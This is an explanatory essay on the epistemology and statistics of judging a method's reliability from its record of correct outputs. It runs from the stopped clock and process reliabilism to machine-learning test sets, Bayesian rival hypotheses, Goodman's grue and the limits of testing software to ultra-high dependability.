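# Do correct outputs show that a method is reliable?

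## What reliability means and what one correct output shows

A method can give a correct answer without being reliable. The textbook case is a stopped clock. Suppose a hallway clock stopped some days ago at 9:12, and a visitor who doesn't know this looks at it at exactly 9:12. The visitor reads the clock properly and gets the right time, but the same glance an hour earlier or later would have given the wrong time. *Knowing What Knowing Is* (Cambridge University Press, 2018) traces the example to Bertrand Russell's 1948 book *Human Knowledge*, and philosophers mostly use it to argue that a true belief can fall short of knowledge. The example also matters to statisticians, engineers, psychologists and people who test AI systems, who all have to judge how far a record of correct answers supports the claim that the method behind them will keep giving correct answers.

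"Method" here means any repeatable way of getting from inputs to outputs, such as a rule of inference, a thermometer, a weather forecaster or a computer program. An output is the belief, answer, forecast or choice that the method produces on one occasion.

The visitor got the correct time from the hallway clock, but the clock is not a reliable method because it is wrong at nearly all other times of day. The visitor may still have good grounds for thinking it reliable, since most hallway clocks work and nothing about this one looked wrong. So a person can have a correct answer and decent grounds for trusting its source even when the source is unreliable.

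### Reliability as a share of correct outputs

Reliability is the share of correct outputs that a method gives, or would give, over a stated range of cases. That share means little until we specify what counts as correct and which cases to include. Lewis Carroll leaves this unsettled for a joke in *The Two Clocks*, which compares a stopped clock with one that loses a minute a day. If we count only the moments when each clock is exactly right, the stopped clock does better, because it is right twice a day, while the slow clock must lose 720 minutes before it is right again, which takes about two years.

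Nobody would choose the stopped clock, yet it is correct as often as a clock that loses a minute a day and is never reset. Suppose that any reading within five minutes of the true time counts as correct. The losing clock is then correct on ten days out of every 720, and the stopped clock for ten minutes out of every 720, which is about 1.4% of the time in both cases. The losing clock is better only over a different range of cases. Someone who sets it on Monday morning and consults it until Friday evening will find it correct every time, whereas the stopped clock will still be correct about 1.4% of the time.

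Carroll's imagined reader objects that a stopped clock, though right twice a day, is no use to someone who can't tell when it is right. Carroll replies that the reader need only watch the clock, and the very moment it is right it will be eight o'clock. The advice is absurd because nobody can tell from the stopped clock alone when it is right, so following the advice takes a second, working clock.

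Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) put reliability at the centre of a theory of knowledge and belief. Goldman argued that a belief is justified if the process that caused it tends to produce true beliefs rather than false ones. The process may sometimes err, and the believer need not know that it is reliable. Philosophers call this view process reliabilism. It explains why seeing a mountain goat at thirty yards justifies a belief better than glimpsing one from far away, and why wishful thinking and guesswork do not justify beliefs. Goldman did not specify exactly how often the process must produce true beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the threshold below 100% and presumably well above 50%.

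The phrase "or would give" in the definition is important because it counts possible uses of the method as well as actual ones. This fits a propensity reading of reliability. On a frequency reading, reliability is the share of correct outputs among the method's actual uses, past and future. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilism* describes a case in which the two readings give different results. Jones, blind from birth, wakes after an operation with perfect eyesight. He sees a lifelike stuffed cat, hears meowing nearby, concludes that the cat is real and, being terrified of cats, dies of a heart attack. His eyesight produced only one belief, which was false, so its reliability is zero on a frequency reading. Yet the operation succeeded, and if Jones had lived, his eyesight would have been as reliable as anyone's. It is equally odd that, on a frequency reading, a clock is 100%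 reliable if someone reads it once, when it happens to be right, and then throws it away.

The propensity reading is the useful one for anyone deciding whether to use a method again, because the next case isn't in the record yet. But nobody can observe a propensity; people can only infer it from the outputs they see. Goldman acknowledged that people ordinarily just assume the observed frequency of truth would be roughly the same in the long run and in realistic circumstances that never came about. He didn't need to defend that assumption because he was describing everyday thought, but anyone who argues from a track record to future performance does need to defend it.

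It can also be unclear which method an output belongs to. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, points out that forming beliefs by reading clocks is clearly a reliable process, and attributes the failure to the environment, which happened to contain a broken clock. But reading this particular clock is an unreliable process, and the visitor's glance was an instance of both. Epistemologists call this the generality problem, because the same belief can be attributed to more general or more specific processes that differ in reliability.

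A person can have a perfectly reliable method without having grounds to think it reliable. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a flawless power of clairvoyance and no evidence for or against his having it. One day Norman comes to believe, through this power, that the President is in New York, and he is right. BonJour held that Norman's belief isn't justified, although Goldman's basic thesis implies that it is. Reliabilists have several replies. Whoever is right about the word "justified", a stranger wondering whether to consult Norman doesn't know that his power is flawless. The stranger needs evidence, and could start by checking Norman's past pronouncements against where the President actually was. Similarly, chicken-sexers can tell male chicks from female ones without being able to explain how, and people trust them because of their past success.

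A low ratio doesn't make every success a fluke. In *Unreliable Knowledge*, Turri notes that Ted Williams, whom he ranks as the best hitter in baseball history, never averaged better than .407 over a season, and that the hockey player Alexander Ovechkin scored on about one shot in eight while leading his league in goals. Many of those hits and goals were still achievements, and Turri concludes that knowledge, too, can come from an unreliable ability. That conclusion is open to dispute, but the examples do differ from the stopped clock. Williams adjusted his swing to where the ball was, whereas the clock's hands stay in the same position whatever the time is. Even so, a .407 hitter gets a hit in only about four official at-bats out of ten, so anyone predicting his next at-bat should expect him to fail.

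### Training data, test sets and the i.i.d. assumption

In machine learning, researchers define the range of cases mathematically and estimate reliability over it directly. Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* uses a spam filter as an illustration. A developer collects many emails labelled "spam" or "not spam" and splits them into training data and a test set. The program learns from the training data, which means that the developer searches through many possible rules for one that fits those emails well. The developer keeps the test set back and uses it only to measure how often the finished rule is right. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes this split as the one simple trick that the whole field depends on.

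The split is necessary because success on the training data can be nearly worthless as evidence. As Grote and his co-authors note, a large neural network (a kind of learning program) trained on random noise will fit that noise closely and then fail on anything new. The network is flexible enough to match whatever data it trains on. A rule that someone chose before looking at the test set can't have been fitted to it in this way. The drawback of the split is that it leaves the filter fewer emails to learn from.

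Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, set out what has to hold before a score on a test set measures anything beyond itself. Write f for the trained model, x₁ to xₙ for the test inputs and y₁ to yₙ for their correct labels, and let ℓ be 1 when the model's label is wrong and 0 when it is right. The score then gives the empirical error, the proportion of mistakes on the test set:

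(1/n) × [ ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

The developer wants to know the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], which is the probability of a mistake on a fresh case (X, Y) from the same source. Reliability over that source is one minus the expected error. To estimate this probability from the proportion of mistakes on the test data, the developer needs enough test cases, and they must be independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). The test data must also be independent of the model, so nobody can have trained it on them.

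"Independent" means that the cases are drawn separately, so that once the source is known, one case gives no information about the next. Twenty copies of one newsletter are not twenty independent emails. "Identically distributed" means that every case comes from the same unchanging source. Emails from ten years ago and emails from this morning probably fail that condition, because spammers have changed their habits. When both conditions hold, the success rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of reliability. A large test set makes a seriously misleading result unlikely, but an unlucky draw can still make a poor model look good, and the mathematics only bounds how often that happens.

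According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, a well-known collection of small images of handwritten digits. Under the i.i.d. assumption, that figure supports a firm expectation about further digits from the same source, but it doesn't by itself support any expectation about digits in photographs of shop signs. An introductory text from Princeton University likewise treats the predictions of fitted models in general as valid only for data points from the same distribution. The i.i.d. assumption is in effect a strict version of the expectation Goldman found in everyday thought, that the observed frequency will repeat itself, and it is precise enough to calculate with.

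### Weighing correct answers against rival explanations

How much a single correct answer shows depends on what else might have produced it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* makes this idea central to its Bayesian account of evidence, which treats degrees of confidence as probabilities and revises them by Bayes' theorem. On this account, evidence supports a hypothesis by undermining its competitors.

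A method answers multiple-choice questions with four options each. One hypothesis is that it is 95% reliable, so that it has a 0.95 chance of getting any given question right. The rival hypothesis is that it guesses, which gives it a 0.25 chance. Assume that the questions are independent and that, before seeing any answers, an observer finds the two hypotheses equally likely. The method then answers one question correctly. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that it is the reliable one is now

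(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.79

One correct answer raises the observer's probability that the method is reliable from 50% to about 79%. The probability of five correct answers in a row is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774, if the method is reliable, and 0.25⁵, or about 0.001, under the alternative hypothesis. After five correct answers, the probability that the method is reliable is therefore about 99.9%. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.25, or 3.8, so a short run of correct answers leads to a high probability from most starting points. An observer who began with a probability of 1% would reach about 4% after one correct answer and 89% after five.

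Correct answers are weaker evidence for a 95% reliable method when the alternative is an 80% reliable method rather than guessing. Each correct answer multiplies the odds by only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. Starting from even odds, five correct answers, which all but eliminated guessing, raise the probability of the 95% hypothesis to only about 0.70. Twenty in a row would raise it to 0.97, but a 95% reliable method gets twenty in a row only about 36% of the time. It is more likely to make at least one mistake. The 80% method is four times as likely to get any given answer wrong, so a single wrong answer cancels out about eight correct ones.

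A third rival hypothesis is that the method has seen the answers in advance and simply repeats them. The chance of a correct answer is then 1, compared with 0.95 if the method is 95% reliable, so each success counts slightly *against* reliability. After five correct answers, the probability of the 95% hypothesis has fallen from 0.50 to about 0.44.

| Rival hypothesis | Chance of a correct answer under the rival | Probability of "95% reliable" after 1 correct | After 5 correct | After 20 correct |
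|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.999 | above 0.999 |
| 80% reliable | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| Has seen the answers | 1 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.26 |

*Each row starts from even odds and assumes an unbroken run of correct answers.*

One wrong answer would rule out perfect copying, but the method could still be copying with occasional mistakes. If it has seen the answers and miscopies one in twenty, its chance of a correct answer is 0.95, the same as the honest method's. Every record then has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the odds between them don't change, however many questions are asked. Telling the two apart requires other evidence, such as results on new questions whose answers could not have leaked, or an examination of how the method produces its answers. The difference matters because the copying method may do no better than chance on the next quiz.

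The choice of rival method to compare against also depends on the setting. Guessing does poorly on four-option questions, but other simple methods can do well elsewhere. Vandenburgh gives the example of a disease that 2% of patients have. A program that always answers "healthy" will be right about 98% of the time without detecting anything, so a long run of correct answers on mostly healthy patients does not distinguish a skilled diagnostic program from this one.

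It takes only a few correct outputs to rule out a bad method, but many to distinguish a good method from a nearly good one. No number of them can rule out an alternative explanation that makes the same successes just as likely. The value of a track record therefore depends on which cases it covers, how many there are, how they were selected, how the answers were checked, and how the method produced those answers.

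## Which cases a reliability claim covers

"The method is reliable" is true or false only once someone specifies which cases count. The glance at the stopped clock was an instance of reading clocks, which is reliable, but also of reading that clock, which is not. We can't use a track record to choose between such descriptions, because each success or failure counts toward every description that fits it.

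### The generality problem

In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) use an everyday case to explain the difficulty. Smith, who has good eyesight and knows her common trees, looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and comes to believe there is a maple near the house. According to process reliabilism, her belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, and it seems obvious that one did.

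Smith's belief formed after light from the tree reached her eyes and set off a series of events in her brain. That exact sequence happened only once, so it can't be right nine times out of ten. Only a repeatable type of process can, and the sequence belongs to an unlimited number of types. Smith formed a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. She also judged that a maple was near from the distinctive look of its leaves, which is much more reliable. And because she was looking through a window, which is a solid object, she named the species of a tree behind a solid obstruction, which people generally do badly. Until someone picks one of these types, reliabilism doesn't imply whether Smith's belief is justified.

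A longer record of the same kind doesn't settle which cases a reliability claim covers. Suppose Smith has named 200 trees from that window, all in summer and all correctly. Her record is perfect whether we describe it as a record of naming trees, of naming trees in leaf, or of naming the trees in her own garden. These descriptions lead to different expectations for January, when the leaves have gone, but her 200 successes fit all three equally well, and so would another 200 in summer.

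Very narrow and very broad types both give absurd results. If the type contains only Smith's one glance, its success rate is 100% simply because her belief was true, and every lucky guess is 100% reliable for the same reason. If the type is as broad as "inferring", a careful proof and a wild leap are equally reliable. Alston (1995), in *How to Think about Reliability*, deals with the narrow extreme by insisting on the propensity reading of reliability, so that even a process that runs only once is judged by how it would perform over a suitable range of cases, but this still requires someone to specify which range is suitable.

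Conee and Feldman require any rule for choosing the type of process to be general and to give sensible verdicts. The rule also must not describe processes in terms that already judge them, such as "belief based on adequate evidence." They compare choosing types case by case to a theory that the "suitable" type of horse wins races, when the only way to identify the suitable horses is to see which ones won. The same thing can happen with a track record, because anyone who chooses the range of cases after seeing the results can include the successes and leave out the failures.

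### Attempts to choose the type

One family of answers draws on psychology. Dutant and Olsson (2013), in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?*, examine a proposal by the philosopher James Beebe. Beebe first groups together processes that solve the same kind of problem, by the same procedure, in minds with the same basic capacities. He then divides the group by any factor that changes the probability of a true belief. For example, seeing in good light counts as a separate type because good light makes Smith more accurate, but seeing on Wednesdays doesn't, because the day makes no difference. On his proposal, the relevant type is the broadest one that no further factor divides.

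Dutant and Olsson prove that this division goes too far. If a type of process produces true beliefs 80% of the time, Beebe's rule requires splitting it into the occasions when the belief was true and those when it was false, because the probability of truth is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. The same is true for any success rate between 0 and 1. The rule can therefore select only types that are perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, and a true belief that came from wishful thinking would count as the product of a perfectly reliable type of process.

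An obvious repair is to ban factors that refer to the outcome itself. Dutant and Olsson reply with a version of Smith who calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. Her method is bad, but it will usually be right when there are maples nearby. The ban doesn't exclude the presence of maples as a factor, because it is distinct from the truth of her belief. The repaired rule would therefore count her as reliable whenever she stood in a maple grove. Kampa has since offered another version of the statistical approach in *A New Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem*.

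In *Algorithm and Parameters*, Lyons avoids the collapse by ignoring anything that doesn't affect the mind's processing. He defines an algorithm as the step-by-step procedure the mind follows from input to output. Parameters are psychological variables, such as attention, mood or the contrast of the image on the retina, that affect the procedure in a lawlike way. Two beliefs come from the same type of process if they share the whole algorithm and all the parameter values. The truth of a belief and the day of the week aren't parameters, because they don't alter the processing. Smith's process is then roughly the visual recognition of natural objects, at a certain image size and contrast, with her attention distributed in a certain way.

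Lyons's typing gives a good account of some lucky answers. Suppose someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. The answer is correct for 2 × 2 but wrong for every other pair of positive whole numbers. Since the person does the same thing each time, the correct answer comes from an unreliable process. The typing is less helpful with a birdwatcher who uses a single procedure for all birds but unknowingly does much better with some species than with others. If the procedure is mostly good, Lyons accepts that even the beliefs about species it consistently gets wrong are highly justified. That may be the right verdict on the birdwatcher, but someone deciding whether to trust the next identification would want the figures for that species. Lyons also separates the process from its environment. He imagines a process that yields mostly true beliefs "over here by these rocks" but not a few feet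 away, and leaves open whether it counts as reliable by the rocks. So even a complete account of the process would not settle which cases a reliability claim covers.

Other philosophers start from ordinary speech. Most people would say that Smith *saw* the maple, without mentioning windows or the outlines of leaves. Olsson (2011), in *The Generality Problem Naturalized*, connects this with a psychological finding about how people name objects. People who see a kitchen chair tend to call it a chair, rather than furniture or a kitchen chair. "Chair" implies that one can sit on it, while "furniture" implies very little and "kitchen chair" adds almost nothing. Olsson predicted that people would settle on similar mid-level categories for ways of forming beliefs, and would therefore tend to agree about which are reliable. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Martin Jönsson tested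 this by showing people clips of characters reaching various conclusions. The viewers converged on the same verbs to describe how the characters reached them, and the more reliable they thought a process was, the more justified they tended to think the belief.

But agreement on a verb only weakly supports a forecast, because one verb can cover cases with very different success rates. Conee and Feldman point out that a hasty glance can show that there is a tree in the backyard but not exactly how many leaves it has. Lyons adds that a theory of how people judge whether beliefs are justified need not be a theory of which beliefs are justified.

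Juan Comesaña and Michael Bishop reply that rival theories face the problem too. Comesaña argues that every theory of justified belief must explain what it is to base a belief on evidence, and that any such explanation will face the same problem. Bishop argues that it arises for any theory on which people can support a belief by saying they formed it reliably. If they are right, the problem is no reason to prefer a rival theory to reliabilism, but it remains unsolved. Bishop's version also applies to people with no interest in theories of justification, since anyone who trusts an answer because of the method's record is supporting a belief by appeal to reliability.

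Goldman questions whether an observer needs to name the type. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts, Henry watches Geraldine shoot baskets. She sinks more than 80% of her shots, using roughly the same technique each time. Henry can't describe how she grips the ball or picks her angle, yet he can properly conclude that she is using some fairly reliable process.

This is surely right, and people trust doctors, mechanics and thermometers on the same basis, but Henry's claim still needs a range of cases. He has seen Geraldine shoot in one gym, presumably undefended, so his evidence supports a claim about more shots of that kind. It gives him much less reason to expect her to make 80% outdoors in a wind or against a tall defender, and he can't tell how much less by counting the baskets again.

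### Reliable when?

A success rate also depends on the period over which we measure it. Frise (2017), in *The reliability problem for reliabilism*, gives the example of storm forecasting. Forecasts are right more often now that forecasters have better instruments, but they may become less accurate if climate change makes the weather more erratic. Frise sets out five ways of choosing the period, which can give different results for the same record.

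Suppose a service issues 1,000 storm forecasts every decade and gets 550 right in its first decade, 700 in its second and 900 in its third. Someone then asks whether the service is reliable, meaning right at least 75% of the time.

| Which forecasts count | Result |
|---|---|
| All forecasts so far | 71.7%: not reliable |
| Forecasts made at around the present time | about 90%, if the near future is like the last decade: reliable |
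| Forecasts from a fixed period, here the second and third decades | 80%: reliable |
| All forecasts up to a chosen date, here the end of the fourth decade | 76.3%, if the fourth decade matches the third: reliable |
| The running total, which must never fall below 75% | 55% after the first decade: not reliable |

*The figures are invented; the five choices are Frise's.*

Someone planning a voyage next week should care most about recent forecasts. But using only recent cases leaves fewer of them, and it still assumes that the instruments and the weather won't change much before the voyage. Frise also points out that agreeing on the type of method doesn't settle which period to count. We could agree that the method is "forecasting storms from satellite images" and still disagree about which years to include.

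Frise thinks that every choice of period causes problems for reliabilism. One complaint is that, for a process close to the threshold for reliability, a single true or false belief could decide whether all the beliefs it produces are justified. *Does reliabilism have a temporality problem?* (2019) replies that none of this is a new reason to reject reliabilism. The complaint about thresholds matters less to someone who wants a forecast, because they can use the percentage of correct outputs, but they still have to choose which years to calculate it from.

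### Reliability close to the case in hand

Alston, as quoted by Conee and Feldman, suggests measuring reliability over "situations of the sort we typically encounter." Conee and Feldman wonder who "we" are, and whether perception during space travel would still be untypical if space travel became common. People may also be unusually perceptive in emergencies, which are rare by definition.

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, approaches the question through machine learning, where researchers can measure a system's accuracy on as many inputs as they like. He imagines a user who can't see a picture and believes what an image-recognition program reports about it. The program was right about more than 90% of the pictures its developers had set aside for testing. But it would do terribly over all possible inputs, because any grid of pixel values is a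 possible input and many of these grids are meaningless static, which the program will usually label anyway. Small changes to a photograph of a yellow bus have also led a program to label it an ostrich.

Realistic pictures can cause failures too. Buijsman describes a 2019 study in which Alcorn and colleagues tested an image model on vehicles in different poses. The model identified vehicles in their usual poses perfectly, but it mistook a motor scooter doing a wheelie for a parachute and an overturned school bus for a snowplough. Over all possible poses, it was wrong 97% of the time. That figure isn't evidence about current models, but it shows how far a success rate can fall when the test includes all possible poses instead of only the usual ones.

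Buijsman argues that reliability must mean accuracy over a smaller range than all possible inputs. Otherwise, virtually no machine-learning system would be reliable, and nobody could get a justified belief from one, though he thinks people plainly can. A sceptic could keep the broader standard and conclude that people aren't justified in believing these systems, but the same reasoning would threaten ordinary eyesight, which also fails in many possible conditions.

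Buijsman argues against keeping the whole range of cases and describing the process more narrowly, as "believing this program when the picture shows a vehicle in its usual pose", because the user reads the label and believes it in every case. Lyons's account and the common-sense one both treat this as a single broad type of process. Beebe's account would divide it, but only by the rule that ends up sorting beliefs into true and false ones.

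Buijsman also doesn't think that "normal circumstances" give the right range of cases. He cites programs that judged gender from photographs of faces. They were about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group with the worst results. All of these faces are normal, and a single average over them would hide the difference. The training data can't define what is normal either, because developers may have left out ordinary cases.

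He proposes measuring reliability over cases that resemble the one in hand, in both input and content. If the program labels a picture as a hammer, the range should include other pictures it labels as hammers and pictures of hammers that it misses. The success must not be an accident, and the range must be large enough that someone who gets 2 × 2 right by adding doesn't count as reliable. By this measure, the gender program counts as reliable for a white man's face but not for an African American woman's.

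Who judges similarity, though? Buijsman mentions that computer scientists have formulas for it. One that he cites, for data such as loan applications, adds up the differences between two inputs x and x′ after dividing each difference by the typical spread of that variable:

distance(x, x′) = |x₁ − x′₁| / s₁ + |x₂ − x′₂| / s₂ + …

Suppose the typical spread is 10 years for age and $20,000 for income. Two applicants who differ by 5 years and $10,000 are then at a distance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. Anyone can check the sum, but it depends on which variables someone chose to include. If the form has no question about self-employment, the distance between a salaried applicant and a self-employed one of the same age and income is 0.

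With pictures, the choice of formula can reverse which cases count as similar. A comparison of pixels rates the altered photograph of the bus as very similar to the original, although the program calls one of them an ostrich. It rates a picture of the bus lying on its side as much less similar, although a person would see the same bus. Somebody must also decide how wide the range of cases should be. Buijsman wants it "reasonably large, but not too large", and insists that nobody should set it by looking at where the method succeeds. That rules out the worst abuses but still allows many different ranges. Rival theories have the same problem. Timothy Williamson holds that people have knowledge only if they are safe from error in similar cases, and Baker-Hytch quotes him acknowledging that this too raises the question of how similar the cases must be.

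Similarity seems the right guide for someone deciding whether to believe a single output. A company deciding whether to install the gender program instead needs the error rate over all the people who will stand in front of the camera. Buijsman's measure won't provide that rate, because he deliberately leaves out the circumstances of use.

A method can also fail on inputs similar to those it handled correctly if the right answer changes. Buijsman recalls that programs for predicting demand worked well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when shoppers wanted far more hand gel and face masks. Fraud detectors had treated a sudden purchase of garden equipment as suspicious, but that stopped being a good sign of fraud. The program's input could be exactly the same before and after the change. A range of cases built from similar inputs would miss this kind of distribution shift unless the date counted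 as part of the input.

### Rules that agree on every case so far

Even when the type, the period and the measure of similarity are settled, a record of past cases fits many rules that predict different results for the next case. The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the classic illustration in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with the word "grue", which he invented for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise.

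Suppose two rules predict the colour of emeralds. The green rule always predicts green. The grue rule predicts green for emeralds first examined by the end of 2030 and blue for all later ones. If jewellers examine 500 emeralds before 2031 and all are green, both rules have been right 500 times out of 500. Each success was equally probable under both rules, so the record doesn't change the odds between them. From 1 January 2031, the rules give different predictions for every newly examined emerald.

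Nobody believes the grue rule, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it from the 500 emeralds alone. Goodman answered the objection that the rule mentions a date by defining a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if someone examines them before the date, and green otherwise. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green". Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. That describes which predictions people make, but a critic can ask why a word's past use should make the next prediction that uses it more likely to come true.

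Computers can follow rules of this kind without anyone intending it. A multiplication routine might keep only the last sixteen binary digits of its result, so that the largest number it can return is 65,535. It would get all 65,025 products from 1 × 1 to 255 × 255 right, but it would give 0 for 256 × 256 and 24,464 for 300 × 300, which should be 90,000. Tests on numbers up to 255 could not distinguish it from a routine that multiplies correctly without limit. Someone who read the code could see the difference, which is one reason to think that knowing the mechanism might help settle which cases a reliability claim covers.

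The no-free-lunch theorems of machine learning put a related point mathematically. David Wolpert proved the version for learning from examples in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). A small case gives the idea. A program has to label objects "yes" or "no" on the basis of three yes-or-no features, so there are eight possible objects. It learns the correct labels of five and must predict the other three. There are 2³ = 8 ways in which those three labels could turn out. Whatever the program predicts, one of the eight ways makes all three predictions right, three make two right, three make one right, and one makes none right. The average number of correct predictions is

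(1 × 3 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.5

which is half of the three. A program that follows the pattern in the first five labels gets this average, and so does a program that predicts the opposite of the pattern. Wolpert's general result is that, averaged over all possible ways of labelling the cases, every learning method has the same expected error on cases it has not seen.

The theorem's average gives equal weight to every possible labelling, and the great majority of labellings have no pattern. This is the same as assuming that a coin toss decided each label separately, so the labels one has seen carry no information about the rest. If the world has regularities, methods that look for the right ones will do better than methods that don't. The theorem is therefore compatible with some learning methods being better than others, although people sometimes take it to rule this out.

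Test scores are still evidence despite the theorem. If coin tosses had decided the labels, a rule fixed in advance would have less than one chance in 10²² of getting 95 or more right out of 100 test cases. A score that high is overwhelming evidence of some regularity, for anyone who already thought one possible, but it doesn't show how far the regularity extends. The i.i.d. assumption, that new cases come from the same source as the tested ones, fills that gap. In the emerald example, the tested cases all date from before 2031, so the two rules differ over whether later emeralds are still cases of the same kind.

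## How many correct outputs are needed

Once a tester has decided which cases count and has drawn a fair (i.i.d.) sample of them, the number of correct outputs needed depends on how reliable the method is claimed to be. A few hundred cases can show that a method is right about nine times out of ten. Showing that it fails less than once in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of running without a failure.

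### Estimating accuracy from a sample

In 1963 the statistician Wassily Hoeffding proved a limit on how often a fair sample misleads. Let p be the method's true accuracy over the range of cases, and p̂ the share it gets right in a sample of n. For any margin ε,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2exp(−2nε²)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. A tester who wants the accuracy to within 5 percentage points, at 95% confidence, sets ε to 0.05 and makes the right-hand side equal to 0.05. This gives n = ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) ≈ 737.8, so 738 cases are enough. If the method gets 90% of them right, the tester can put its accuracy between 85% and 95%, and a procedure like this will go wrong at most one time in twenty.

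The formula doesn't include the number of cases outside the sample, so 738 cases are enough whether the method is later used on ten thousand cases or ten billion. Raising the confidence to 99.9% with the same margin only about doubles the sample, to 1,521 cases. Narrowing the margin takes many more, because halving it quadruples the sample. A margin of one point takes 18,445 cases, and a tenth of a point takes 1.8 million. All these figures assume that the cases are independent. If the 738 cases are emails that turn out to be 37 newsletters in about twenty copies each, the tester has only 37 independent cases and a margin of 22 points.

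Hoeffding's bound holds whatever the true accuracy is, but its margin is wider than necessary for methods that rarely fail. The MNIST test set has 10,000 handwritten digits, so an accuracy of 99.87% means 13 mistakes. The bound uses only the sample size and gives a margin of about 1.4 points, which allows an error rate as high as 1.5%. A calculation that also uses the 13 mistakes gives an error rate between about 0.07% and 0.22%.

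### Runs without a failure

The simplest calculation of this kind is for a method that hasn't failed at all. If it fails with probability p on each case, the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester asks how large p could be before such a run became a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, and so

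p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 successes and no failures, the tester can put the failure rate below about 1%. The exact calculation gives 299 successes.

| Claimed limit on the failure rate | Successes needed, with no failures | Time at one case a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million | 5.7 years |
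| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion | 5,700 years |

*All rows use 95% confidence.*

The 95% means that a method with a failure rate of 1% or more would have failed at least once in 299 cases at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that this method's failure rate is below 1%. To calculate that, the tester needs a starting probability, just as the observer of the quiz did.

Good methods often fail this test. A method that makes a mistake once in 200 cases has half the error rate that the claim allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting 299 cases in a row right. Even a method that makes a mistake once in 1,000 cases has about a one-in-four chance of failing the test. A tester who wants to allow for one failure must plan for 473 cases, and one who wants to allow for two must plan for 628. The calculation also assumes that the tester chose the method beforehand, rather than picking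 the best of many after seeing their results.

### One failure in a billion hours

Civil aircraft regulators require some critical systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over thirty years, and each aircraft carries many such systems. By the rule of three, showing that one system meets the requirement takes 3 billion failure-free hours.

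Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, because it gives a probability for the thing people care about, which is whether the system will fail in the hours ahead. They assume that the software fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, so its chance of surviving t hours is e^(−λt). The observer doesn't know λ and starts by treating every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, Bayes' theorem turns this into a distribution for λ with density t₀e^(−λt₀), which favours low rates more strongly the longer the run. Averaging the chance of survival over that distribution gives

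P(no failure in the next t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t + t₀)

with the integral running from zero to infinity. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the system has a 99% chance of getting through a ten-hour flight and a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours. Its chance of surviving a year of continuous running is only 10%. For an even chance of lasting a billion hours, the observer must first watch it run for a billion hours.

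Littlewood and Strigini treat all failure rates as equally plausible, which puts nearly all the weight on high ones. They concede that this is unrealistic but argue that no way of representing ignorance will close a gap of several orders of magnitude. Their result also agrees with the rule of three, since the same distribution gives a 95% probability that λ is below 3/t₀.

Can an observer with real prior knowledge do better? Littlewood and Strigini describe such an observer with two numbers, a and b, which work roughly as though the observer had already seen a failures in b hours. The chance of surviving t more hours becomes

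((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

Littlewood and Strigini then take a system that must have a 50% chance of lasting a million hours and has run for 1,000 hours without failing. One starting belief that leads to the required 50% has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2, but someone with that belief would have given the system a 45.8% chance before the test. Someone with another suitable starting belief would have given it 49.9%. The test therefore added only about four percentage points in the first case and a tenth of a point in the second. They conclude that anyone who claims very high reliability after a feasible test must have had strong grounds for believing in it beforehand.

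A system can have such reliability even if no one can show it in advance. Littlewood and Strigini mention the Bell telephone switches in the United States, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990. The evidence came from many switches in everyday use, when the telephone company already depended on them.

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached much the same conclusion at about the same time by calculating how long testing would take. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. The expected wait for a single failure is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000, and one failure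 gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate. Fixing faults as they appear makes testing more efficient, but by their calculations nowhere near efficient enough.

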